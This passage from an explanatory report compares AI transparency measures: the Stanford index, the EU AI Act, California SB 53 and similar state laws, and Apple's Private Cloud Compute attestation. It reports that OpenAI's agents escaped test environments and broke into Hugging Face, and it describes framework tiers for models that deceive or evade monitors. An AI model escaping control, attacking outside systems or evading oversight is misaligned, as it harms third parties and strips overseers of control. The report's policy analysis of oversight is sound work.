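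The index doesn't measure safety, so the gap between IBM's 95 and xAI's 14 is no evidence that Granite is safer than Grok. The researchers can confirm that a company has made a statement, but they usually can't confirm that the statement is correct. For example, one indicator requires a company to publish the default system prompt for at least one of its products. xAI's public repository appears to meet that requirement, yet in July 2025 it lacked the three lines that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts.

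Companies can meet some indicators only by giving outsiders the means to check their claims. Seven clearly belong in this group: access to the training data, enough detail to reproduce that data, training code, downloadable weights, and the code and prompts needed to rerun the developer's tests of abilities, of risks and of safeguards. IBM earned six of the seven, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI earned none. The scores of those four therefore rest largely on claims that readers have to trust, apart from things that are public by nature, such as terms of use.

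IBM's result also shows that companies can tailor their answers to the Index, since nearly all of IBM's answers followed the format of the examples the researchers had supplied. But IBM also released code and weights and gave outside parties such as auditors access to its training data, which took more than well-written answers. The Stanford institutes that house the Index have partnerships with IBM and Google, which the researchers say didn't affect the scores.

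### Downloadable weights compared with a system card

Lambert and his colleagues also complained that publishing the weights and training data was worth only 3 points out of 100. The Index's creators replied that releasing weights helped a developer on six indicators. The critics found that GPT-4 had earned five of those six although its weights were secret.

The 2025 scores of DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 4 show the effect of this weighting. Anyone could download DeepSeek-R1, whereas Anthropic kept Claude 4's weights private but published a long system card for it.

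| Share of points earned for | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 44% | 0% |
| Information about the model itself | 75% | 25% |
| Risks | 20% | 60% |
| Safeguards in the model | 20% | 80% |
| Monitoring after release | 0% | 57% |
| Total score | 32 | 46 |

Claude 4 has the higher total, but an outsider who wants to test a model independently can do more with DeepSeek-R1.

Outsiders faced the same choice in 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable models with open weights and found that none came with a data recipe, an account of the training data detailed enough for others to build something similar. Anyone who downloads one of these models gets white-box access and could search it for a hidden trigger like the contractor's in the lender example. But they might have no document that would reveal a badly chosen training target like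 the lender's six months.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, is a closed model. The public can read about Anthropic's tests and safeguards but can't rerun the tests on the model alone. Mozilla notes that the ranking it uses scores Fable 5 as a deployed system with fallbacks, so a different model may answer some requests. Even someone who obtained the weights would therefore not have everything that produces the answers. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns developers' model cards, including the one for Fable 5, into trading cards, which lets readers compare the safety evidence and spot gaps, such as a missing test. To find a wrong result, they would need access to the model or the company's records.

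Developers can release both a model's weights and its documentation. Mozilla describes a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code.

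## Documentation under the EU AI Act

Companies decide whether to publish a model card or system card and what to put in it, but the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, makes some documentation compulsory for organisations that offer AI in the EU. They must record, among other things, what they designed a model to optimise for. The public learned only through OpenAI's voluntary disclosure that GPT-4o's training had rewarded thumbs-up ratings. Under the Act, a regulator can demand this kind of information, but business customers and the public mostly can't.

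The European Commission, the EU's executive body, regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Grok, through its AI Office. National authorities will supervise most "high-risk" systems, a category that depends largely on what a system is used for, such as hiring, credit scoring or welfare.

### The regulator's version and the customer's version

Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model (the company or other body that puts it on the market) must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give a shorter version to businesses that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

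*Annex XI* of the EU AI Act requires the authorities' version to include the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". *Annex XII*, which covers the customers' version, includes the model's intended tasks, its architecture, and the type and origin of its training data, but has no item on optimisation. A bank that builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model therefore has no explicit right to learn whether training rewarded the model for pleasing users. It could argue that it needs to know this to understand the model's limitations, which the Act entitles it to do.

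Most providers will probably use the form in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted as a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. Tick-boxes on the form show who may receive each answer. The last column of the table below adds what the public summary covers.

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Business customers | Public |
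|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the model is designed to optimise for | On request | On request | No | No |
| How and why the provider made its main training choices | On request | On request | No | No |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | A range | A range | No |
| Computing power used in training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No | No |
| Kinds of training data | On request | On request | Yes | Yes |

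The AI Office receives the completed form only if it asks for it. Its request must state a legal basis and a purpose, and cover only items that are strictly necessary for its work. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office, and they and the Office must protect any trade secrets in the answers. Providers who sign the Code agree to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years and to answer customers' justified requests for more information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances.

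The form recommends about 400 words to describe the whole training process, including what the model is designed to optimise for. Its sample answer describes a model that first learns to predict the next word and then trains on "a dataset of human preferences". OpenAI could truthfully have written much the same about GPT-4o without mentioning thumbs-up ratings. The AI Office can ask for more detail, but such a general answer gives it little reason to think it needs to.

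Providers of freely licensed open models don't have to write either version of the documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk". The developers of an ordinary open model may therefore never have to record what they were optimising for, although anyone can examine its weights.

### Extra duties for the most capable models

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold meant to capture the most capable models. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Annex XI also requires them to document their test methods and results and, where applicable, how the software components feed into one another. This account of the components is the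 closest the rules for general-purpose models come to requiring a description of the decision pipeline.

No outside body has to approve a general-purpose model before its release. Providers write their own documentation and are responsible for their own tests. The Code's safety chapter also calls for independent evaluation of the most capable models, with exceptions such as when a provider can't find qualified evaluators.

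Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, objects that providers still decide which of their judgements are worth disclosing. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task but declined. This makes the tests less likely to miss a dangerous ability but more likely to report one the model lacks. OpenAI disclosed the rule in its system card, but as part of the test method, not as a choice about which error to prefer. Another provider could count refusals as failures and report a lower figure for an equally capable model. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points at which providers make such choices, so that providers would have to explain each choice and others could compare the explanations.

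### Who signed the Code

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies had signed the Code of Practice by 1 August 2025. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code restricts innovation. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is on the list.

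Companies that haven't signed the Code must still obey the Act, but they have to show their compliance another way. xAI, for example, rejected the chapter that contains the documentation form, but it must still tell the AI Office what its models are designed to optimise for. The European Commission has said it will concentrate on whether signatories follow the Code, which should mean less paperwork for them, although signing doesn't prove compliance.

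### What the public summaries contain

The summary of training content is the only Article 53 document that the Act requires providers to publish in full. The AI Office issued a six-page template for it in July 2025. Providers first identify themselves and the model and describe the training data in general terms. They then list their sources under headings for public datasets, private datasets, material collected from websites, user data and synthetic data (data generated by other AI models). Finally, they explain how they respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

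The template does not cover the training objective. A completed summary could reveal that a provider trains on its users' conversations, but not that the provider rewards the model for gaining their approval.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, looked for public summaries of training content in January 2026. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They then searched an index of open models and found four from other developers, plus a Microsoft document that resembled the template but wasn't labelled as a summary. They scored these against 242 criteria, with a transparency score for qualities such as completeness and clarity, and a usefulness score for how easily people could find and understand the information.

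| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% | 97% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88% | 71% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 83% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% | 25% |

Bielik's summary describes Polish and EU legal texts, as well as Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two regional languages of Poland, but refers readers to other papers for some of its sources. Bria AI's high score was easier to achieve because it trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires little detail. When asked whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft replied that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

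The scores measure how well a developer completed the template. Blankvoort and colleagues don't describe comparing any summary with the training data, and the second evaluator reviewed the first one's scores instead of scoring independently. Still, changing a few debatable marks would not close the gap between Phi-4 and the rest.

The missing summaries are the more important finding, though not all of them are violations, because providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the Dublin research group behind the study, lists 46 models without a summary, a count it describes as preliminary. Some large companies name broad categories instead of sources. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, which includes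 datasets that Google "acquires or generates in the course of its business operations", a description that excludes almost nothing.

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that more detailed lists would still leave out the reasons behind them. For example, outsiders don't know how companies' web crawlers (programs that collect pages) decide which pages to fetch first. Research on crawlers shows that these decisions can favour older, well-linked sites in English. Orr adds that developers usually write their documentation afterwards and present improvised decisions as an orderly plan. The Code's form includes the reasons for training choices and how the provider selected its data, but only the authorities can request those answers.

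### What the Commission can demand

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It can now fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

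Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. If these aren't enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, "including source code". Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to make changes, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

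The training code would probably be the AI Office's best evidence for checking what a company said it was optimising for, because it shows how the developers combined the rewards. As with GPT-4o, neither the model's answers nor its weights would show how much each reward had counted. Article 92 does not make clear whether "source code" includes training code.

The AI Office would also need people to do the work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers took effect.

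The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the requests covered how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the Commission asked more than 30 companies, including developers that hadn't published a training summary, how they comply with copyright rules. Neither account mentions training objectives.

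Virkkunen didn't name the companies that received the safety questions. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as companies under investigation. Their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews story, says the AI Office sent its requests after finding that the two companies' voluntary disclosures were insufficient.

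Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a model that escapes during testing may be exempt. It is also doubtful whether the documentation duties would apply to a powerful model that a company keeps for internal use.

### High-risk systems

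The technical file for a high-risk system must also state what the system is designed to optimise for. Annex IV lists this alongside the system's general logic, main design choices, data and test results. If the hypothetical lender operated in the EU, its credit-scoring system would count as high-risk. Its developers would have to record that the model predicts a missed payment within six months, and an inspector could compare this with the five-year claim the lender makes to applicants.

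Most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems, including systems for credit, hiring and welfare, assess their own compliance and sign a declaration. Nobody outside the provider has to read the technical file before the system goes into use. Remote biometric identification and certain other biometric systems need an outside assessor, known as a notified body, unless the provider has fully applied official technical standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the product's usual approval process, which often involves a notified body.

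National authorities can request the technical file, which providers must keep for ten years, and can examine the training data. They can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have failed or proved insufficient.

High-risk systems must also record events automatically while they run. Providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) must keep the logs they control for at least six months. If the logs included the figures sent to the model, they could show that the lender had confused monthly and yearly income. However, the Act sets only general aims for logs outside remote biometric identification, so a provider could comply without recording every input.

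Deployers receive instructions that cover the system's intended purpose, accuracy, known risks and limits, and how to interpret and oversee its output. The Act does not list the training objective among the required contents. The public will be able to search an EU database for a system's purpose and a brief description of its inputs and operating logic. The database is similar to the register in which Amsterdam listed Smart Check. Public bodies must also register their own use of most high-risk systems. Entries on policing, migration and border control will go into a section that the public can't see.

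Under Article 86, people significantly affected by a decision can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected loan applicant might learn that their score was 52, that the lender requires 60, and that high debts lowered the score. It is unclear whether the lender would also have to disclose that the score predicts only the first six months of the loan. An applicant who didn't know this could dispute the debts but would have no reason to dispute what the score predicts.

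Most of these duties were due to apply in August 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the EU postponed them with the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Many systems already in use by those dates will be exempt until their makers significantly change the design, although public authorities' systems must comply by a final deadline.

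National regulators may need the extra time. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would be their single contact point for enforcement. Only eight had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

### Trade secrets and public oversight

Companies have a plausible reason to tell a regulator more than they tell the public, and they would probably be franker with it about how they reward their models. The AI Office can obtain, in confidence, the technical details that Google says would help rivals. It can also ask follow-up questions and fine companies that don't answer, which readers of a system card can't do.

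But outsiders can't confirm that companies give the AI Office better answers, because the answers are secret. The AI Office evidently wasn't satisfied with the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed voluntarily. If the companies then provided fuller ones, the threat of a fine may have mattered more than the promise of confidentiality.

Outsiders can't tell how closely the AI Office examines what it receives. When journalists asked in September 2026 which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU, the Commission declined to comment, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Unlike the Digital Services Act, the AI Act has no provision for vetted researchers to apply for non-public data. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on others' models. These help most when an insider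 already knows that something is wrong, because a customer who has never seen what a model was designed to optimise for can't report that the company's description is false.

This secrecy goes further than protecting trade secrets requires. The AI Office could publish how many providers it has asked about their training objectives, how many answered, and whether it tested any of the answers against code or a model, without revealing any provider's rewards.

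## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It makes the largest AI companies publish their safety rules, and the state can fine them for breaking those rules. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, lets companies give regulators most of their documentation in confidence. New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's, but only Illinois will make companies hire an independent auditor.

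### What SB 53 requires

AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the full text of SB 53 in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

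The law addresses catastrophic risk, so it would not have covered GPT-4o's flattery. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

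| What developers or their staff report | Who sees it |
|---|---|
| Safety framework (large developers only) | The public |
| Report on each new model at release | The public |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use (large developers only) | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Critical safety incidents | The Office of Emergency Services; the public gets anonymised totals each year from 2027 |
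| Whistleblowers' reports to the state | The attorney general; the public gets anonymised totals each year from 2027 |

A developer's framework must describe, among other things, how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does in response, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside assessors. The developer chooses these rules itself but must follow them. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

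The release report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. The report does not have to cover what the developer trained the model to maximise, which the EU's AI Office can ask for. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must explain what kind of information they removed and keep the unredacted version for five years.

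A model can also do harm before its release, for example by getting around the company's oversight while staff are using the model. Large developers therefore send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this risk, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The public can't obtain incident reports, whistleblowers' reports or these summaries through a public-records request.

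Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts even if no one is injured, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer could argue that it had no duty to report such a break-in unless someone was hurt.

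SB 53 also forbids developers from silencing or punishing staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing the protection. An engineer who designs training rewards might not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law would still protect reports of lawbreaking.

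Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which apply to large developers and go up to $1 million per violation. Violations include missing documents, unreported incidents, misleading statements about risk and breaches of the developer's own framework. A misleading statement isn't a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. For any developer that counts as large, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue, while the EU's fines can reach 3 percent.

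### The case for "trust but verify"

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the bill as a stricter version of the present law. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. State senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 to follow that approach, according to his press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

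*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, makes the fullest case for the design. It argues that lawmakers who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may expose the public to serious harm. Because the companies have much of the expertise, the state lets them choose their own safety practices, but makes them disclose the evidence behind those practices and gives public bodies the power to check it. What the state learns can then inform stricter laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three states' laws, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

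Another advantage of the design is that a company can no longer drop a voluntary safety promise silently, as it could before 2026. It must publish the change and defend it, and anyone who saved the old version can compare the two.

Critics reply that the law relies heavily on trust and provides little verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the legislature weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

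The text of the law supports the critics. California kept the companies' statements about catastrophic risk but dropped the annual audit that would have tested them. The law gives no outsider the right to test a model, read its logs or interview staff. A large developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but the law sets no minimum for what those assessors do or see. Ziosi and colleagues partly agree with the critics, saying California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Contributors to their report have since moved to Anthropic and OpenAI, which the law regulates, and to the Office of Emergency Services, which administers it.

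### Audits in New York and Illinois

All three states require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. They differ most on audits.

| Law | Enacted | Takes effect | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Not required |
| RAISE Act, New York | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Not required |
| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Illinois | July 2026 | 1 January 2027, but frameworks and audits only from 1 January 2028 | Required every year for large developers |

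*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says that New York initially passed an audit requirement similar to Illinois's, then removed it after months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence. Illinois also faced heavy lobbying, though Anthropic and OpenAI didn't take part.

Illinois requires a developer to hire an independent third party to audit its compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law also sets rules on the auditor's access, record-keeping and publication of results, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the frameworks and audits start in January 2028, a year after disclosures to the state and whistleblower protection.

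The auditor will compare a company's conduct with the company's own framework, so a company that has promised little can pass easily. The audit should still show whether staff did the assessments that the company says they do, which readers can't tell from the framework. Its findings will be more convincing if the auditor also works inside the company and tests its models, rather than only reading documents.

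California has started to regulate AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. According to the Transparency Coalition, a 2026 measure, SB 813, asks a state agency to work with outside groups to develop standards for auditors, and another, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors and bars unregistered firms from auditing AI.

### How specific the frameworks are

Twelve companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul and before SB 53 took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

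Much of the problem was the wording. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as pausing development. Several measured a model's risk relative to competitors' models, so they could become more reckless without breaking their own rules as long as their competitors did too. All 12 companies scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk they would accept. Seven scored zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic described a role similar to a chief risk officer.

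These are hard tests for a young industry, and the benchmark builds on a proposal by one of the study's own researchers. But a company that matched the best practice in any of the 12 frameworks on every criterion would have scored 51 percent, almost three times the median, so the low scores don't come only from comparing AI with nuclear power. The study grades written frameworks rather than companies' conduct, and a company that carefully follows a vague framework may be safer than one that ignores a precise one. The study also can't show whether companies wrote better frameworks once SB 53 made them binding.

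The new law could make companies' frameworks vaguer. A company that commits to stop training when a model passes a named test risks a fine if it continues, and it would have a much better defence if it had committed only to "appropriate" measures. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what would count as a company violating its own framework.

### Testing one of OpenAI's commitments

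OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 and written partly to satisfy SB 53, covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines three tiers for each except manipulation. For loss of control, a tier 1 model deceives people only in narrow scenarios where a tester has prompted it heavily. A tier 2 model does sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its written reasoning. At tier 3, monitoring can no longer rule out that the model has escaped human control.

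OpenAI states in the framework that it currently estimates how likely and how severe harm from loss of control would be. Few statements in the document are more definite. An outsider might want to know whether OpenAI made these estimates for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026.

A model's system card is the obvious place to look for its risk tiers. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports on an analysis by the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, that found no risk tiers for GPT-6 Astra or the two GPT-5.6 releases before it. OpenAI had assessed the models under an older set of rules, its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks. But the Midas Project says those rules don't include an assessment of loss of control.

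Several explanations fit what outsiders can see. OpenAI may never have made the estimate, in which case it seems to have broken its framework. It could point out that it promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and described most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. Or OpenAI may have made the estimate and kept it private. It would then have kept its commitment to assess the risk but apparently breached SB 53, which requires the release report to summarise assessments made under the framework. OpenAI may also believe that its existing tests amount to such an estimate. It told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance and that the new framework explains how its existing practices align with the law.

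An outsider can therefore establish that the tiers are missing, but not whether OpenAI broke its commitment. That would require seeing the internal assessment, if there is one, or interviewing the staff who would have written it. The model's weights would not help, because the question is what people at OpenAI did. If OpenAI had published a tier, an evaluator would need to test Astra against the company's monitors to check whether it was the right one. Research on the model's internals might then help show whether Astra was hiding something.

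The Midas Project had made a similar complaint in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber risk as "high", which under its rules called for safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model couldn't, but admitted that it had no definitive test and relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Outsiders can read the rule and decide what they think it means, but OpenAI's defence also depends on its judgement about the model's independence, which they can't examine.

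### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In February the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Unfair competition claims can be based on breaches of other laws, so the case may still involve SB 53.

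Bonta alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted it. According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is right, the public learned the number from a lawsuit, since SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential and the first anonymised totals aren't due until January 2027. The complaint doesn't establish how many of these cases, if any, met SB 53's narrow definition of an incident.

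The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). But OpenAI's spokesman said the company had dealt constructively with Bonta's office, had published detailed technical and independent reports, and was being singled out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

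These are one side's allegations, but they bear on the argument for "trust but verify". The state's main power to verify is to demand documents once it suspects something. If Bonta's account is accurate, a company can resist those demands for months, during which an auditor with a standing right of access would already have had access.

According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Attorney General Bonta is now co-sponsoring AB 1, a bill to change the law that was introduced on 7 December 2026. It would place outside evaluators inside frontier developers, strengthen enforcement and lower the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who supports the bill, thinks it brings SB 53 closer to what it should have been.

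### Federal access before release

Congress could override these state laws. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports on a bipartisan draft, not yet formally introduced, that would for three years block state laws specifically regulating AI model development. The federal government has also actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

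The federal government has chosen a different kind of inspection. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement in which companies give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this has become a licensing system in practice. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed unavailable until 1 July.

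Federal officials can examine a model itself before its public release, but SB 53 doesn't give California that right. In California, though, anyone can read a company's own rules and complain when something is missing, as the Midas Project did. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in November that the administration wouldn't disclose how the federal arrangement works, so outsiders can't tell what officials test for or what result would make them object to a release.

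## Software verification in Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Suppose federal officials test a new model in March and find nothing dangerous. In April, the company starts selling a chatbot under the same name. The officials' findings apply to the chatbot only if it runs the model they tested, and the test provides no evidence that it does. Similarly, people who read X's ranking code couldn't confirm that X was running it.

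Apple designed its Private Cloud Compute service, announced in June 2024 and launched that October, to supply this kind of evidence. The service handles requests from Apple Intelligence (the AI features on iPhones, iPads and Macs) that are too demanding for the device. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that a Mac proofread text on its own but sent text to the cloud servers to summarise it, without telling the user which it was doing. Anyone who asks for a summary of a private email therefore sends the email to those servers.

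Apple promises that the servers will use a request only to answer it and will then delete it. Encryption can't guarantee this by itself, because the model has to process the request unencrypted. The promise therefore depends on what the server's software does, so users need evidence of which software is running.

### How a phone checks a server

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a software check that starts with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. SHA-256, a common method, gives 64 characters for a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. Apple computes hashes, which it calls measurements, of all the code in each release of its server software.

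Apple adds these hashes to a transparency log, a public list that it can extend but can't edit without leaving evidence. The log stores its entries in a Merkle tree, built by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single top hash remains that depends on every entry. Proving that a release is in a log of a million entries takes about 20 hashes, because 20 rounds of pairing reduce a million entries to one. Anyone who saved an earlier top hash can check that the current log still contains everything the earlier one did.

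The next step is remote attestation, in which a machine's hardware signs a statement of what software the machine is running. Each server has a Secure Enclave, a security processor designed so that no software can copy its private key. Apple says the hardware in its devices records hashes of the system software during start-up and includes them in the signed statement. The servers use the same security technology. Each server's statement also covers a public encryption key belonging to that server.

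Before sending a request, the phone checks the statement's signature against a certificate for the server's chip and looks for the hashes in the log. It encrypts the request for this server only if both checks succeed. AI Engineer's *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute*, based on a talk by Jonathan Mortensen, who sells a similar service, explains that the statement has to cover the encryption key. Otherwise, a server could prove that it was running approved software and then have the phone encrypt the request for a different machine.

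If an Apple engineer added a line of code that saved every request, the altered software would have a new hash. If Apple left that hash out of the log, phones wouldn't send anything to servers running it. If Apple added the hash, the entry would stay there permanently, and Apple has promised to publish the software behind every entry. Apple could still make the change, but not secretly, whereas people reading X's published code had no such assurance.

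Apple publishes the software within 90 days of logging it, or once relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner. The phone checks only that the software's hash is in the log, so it may send requests to software that nobody outside Apple has had a chance to read.

Apple also restricts what the approved software can do. The servers have no remote login for staff, and only pre-approved measurements and log entries can leave them. Each restart replaces the keys that encrypt stored data, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable. An outside company relays the requests and hides the user's internet address, so an attacker who controls one server can't easily direct a particular person's requests to it.

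### What outsiders can download and test

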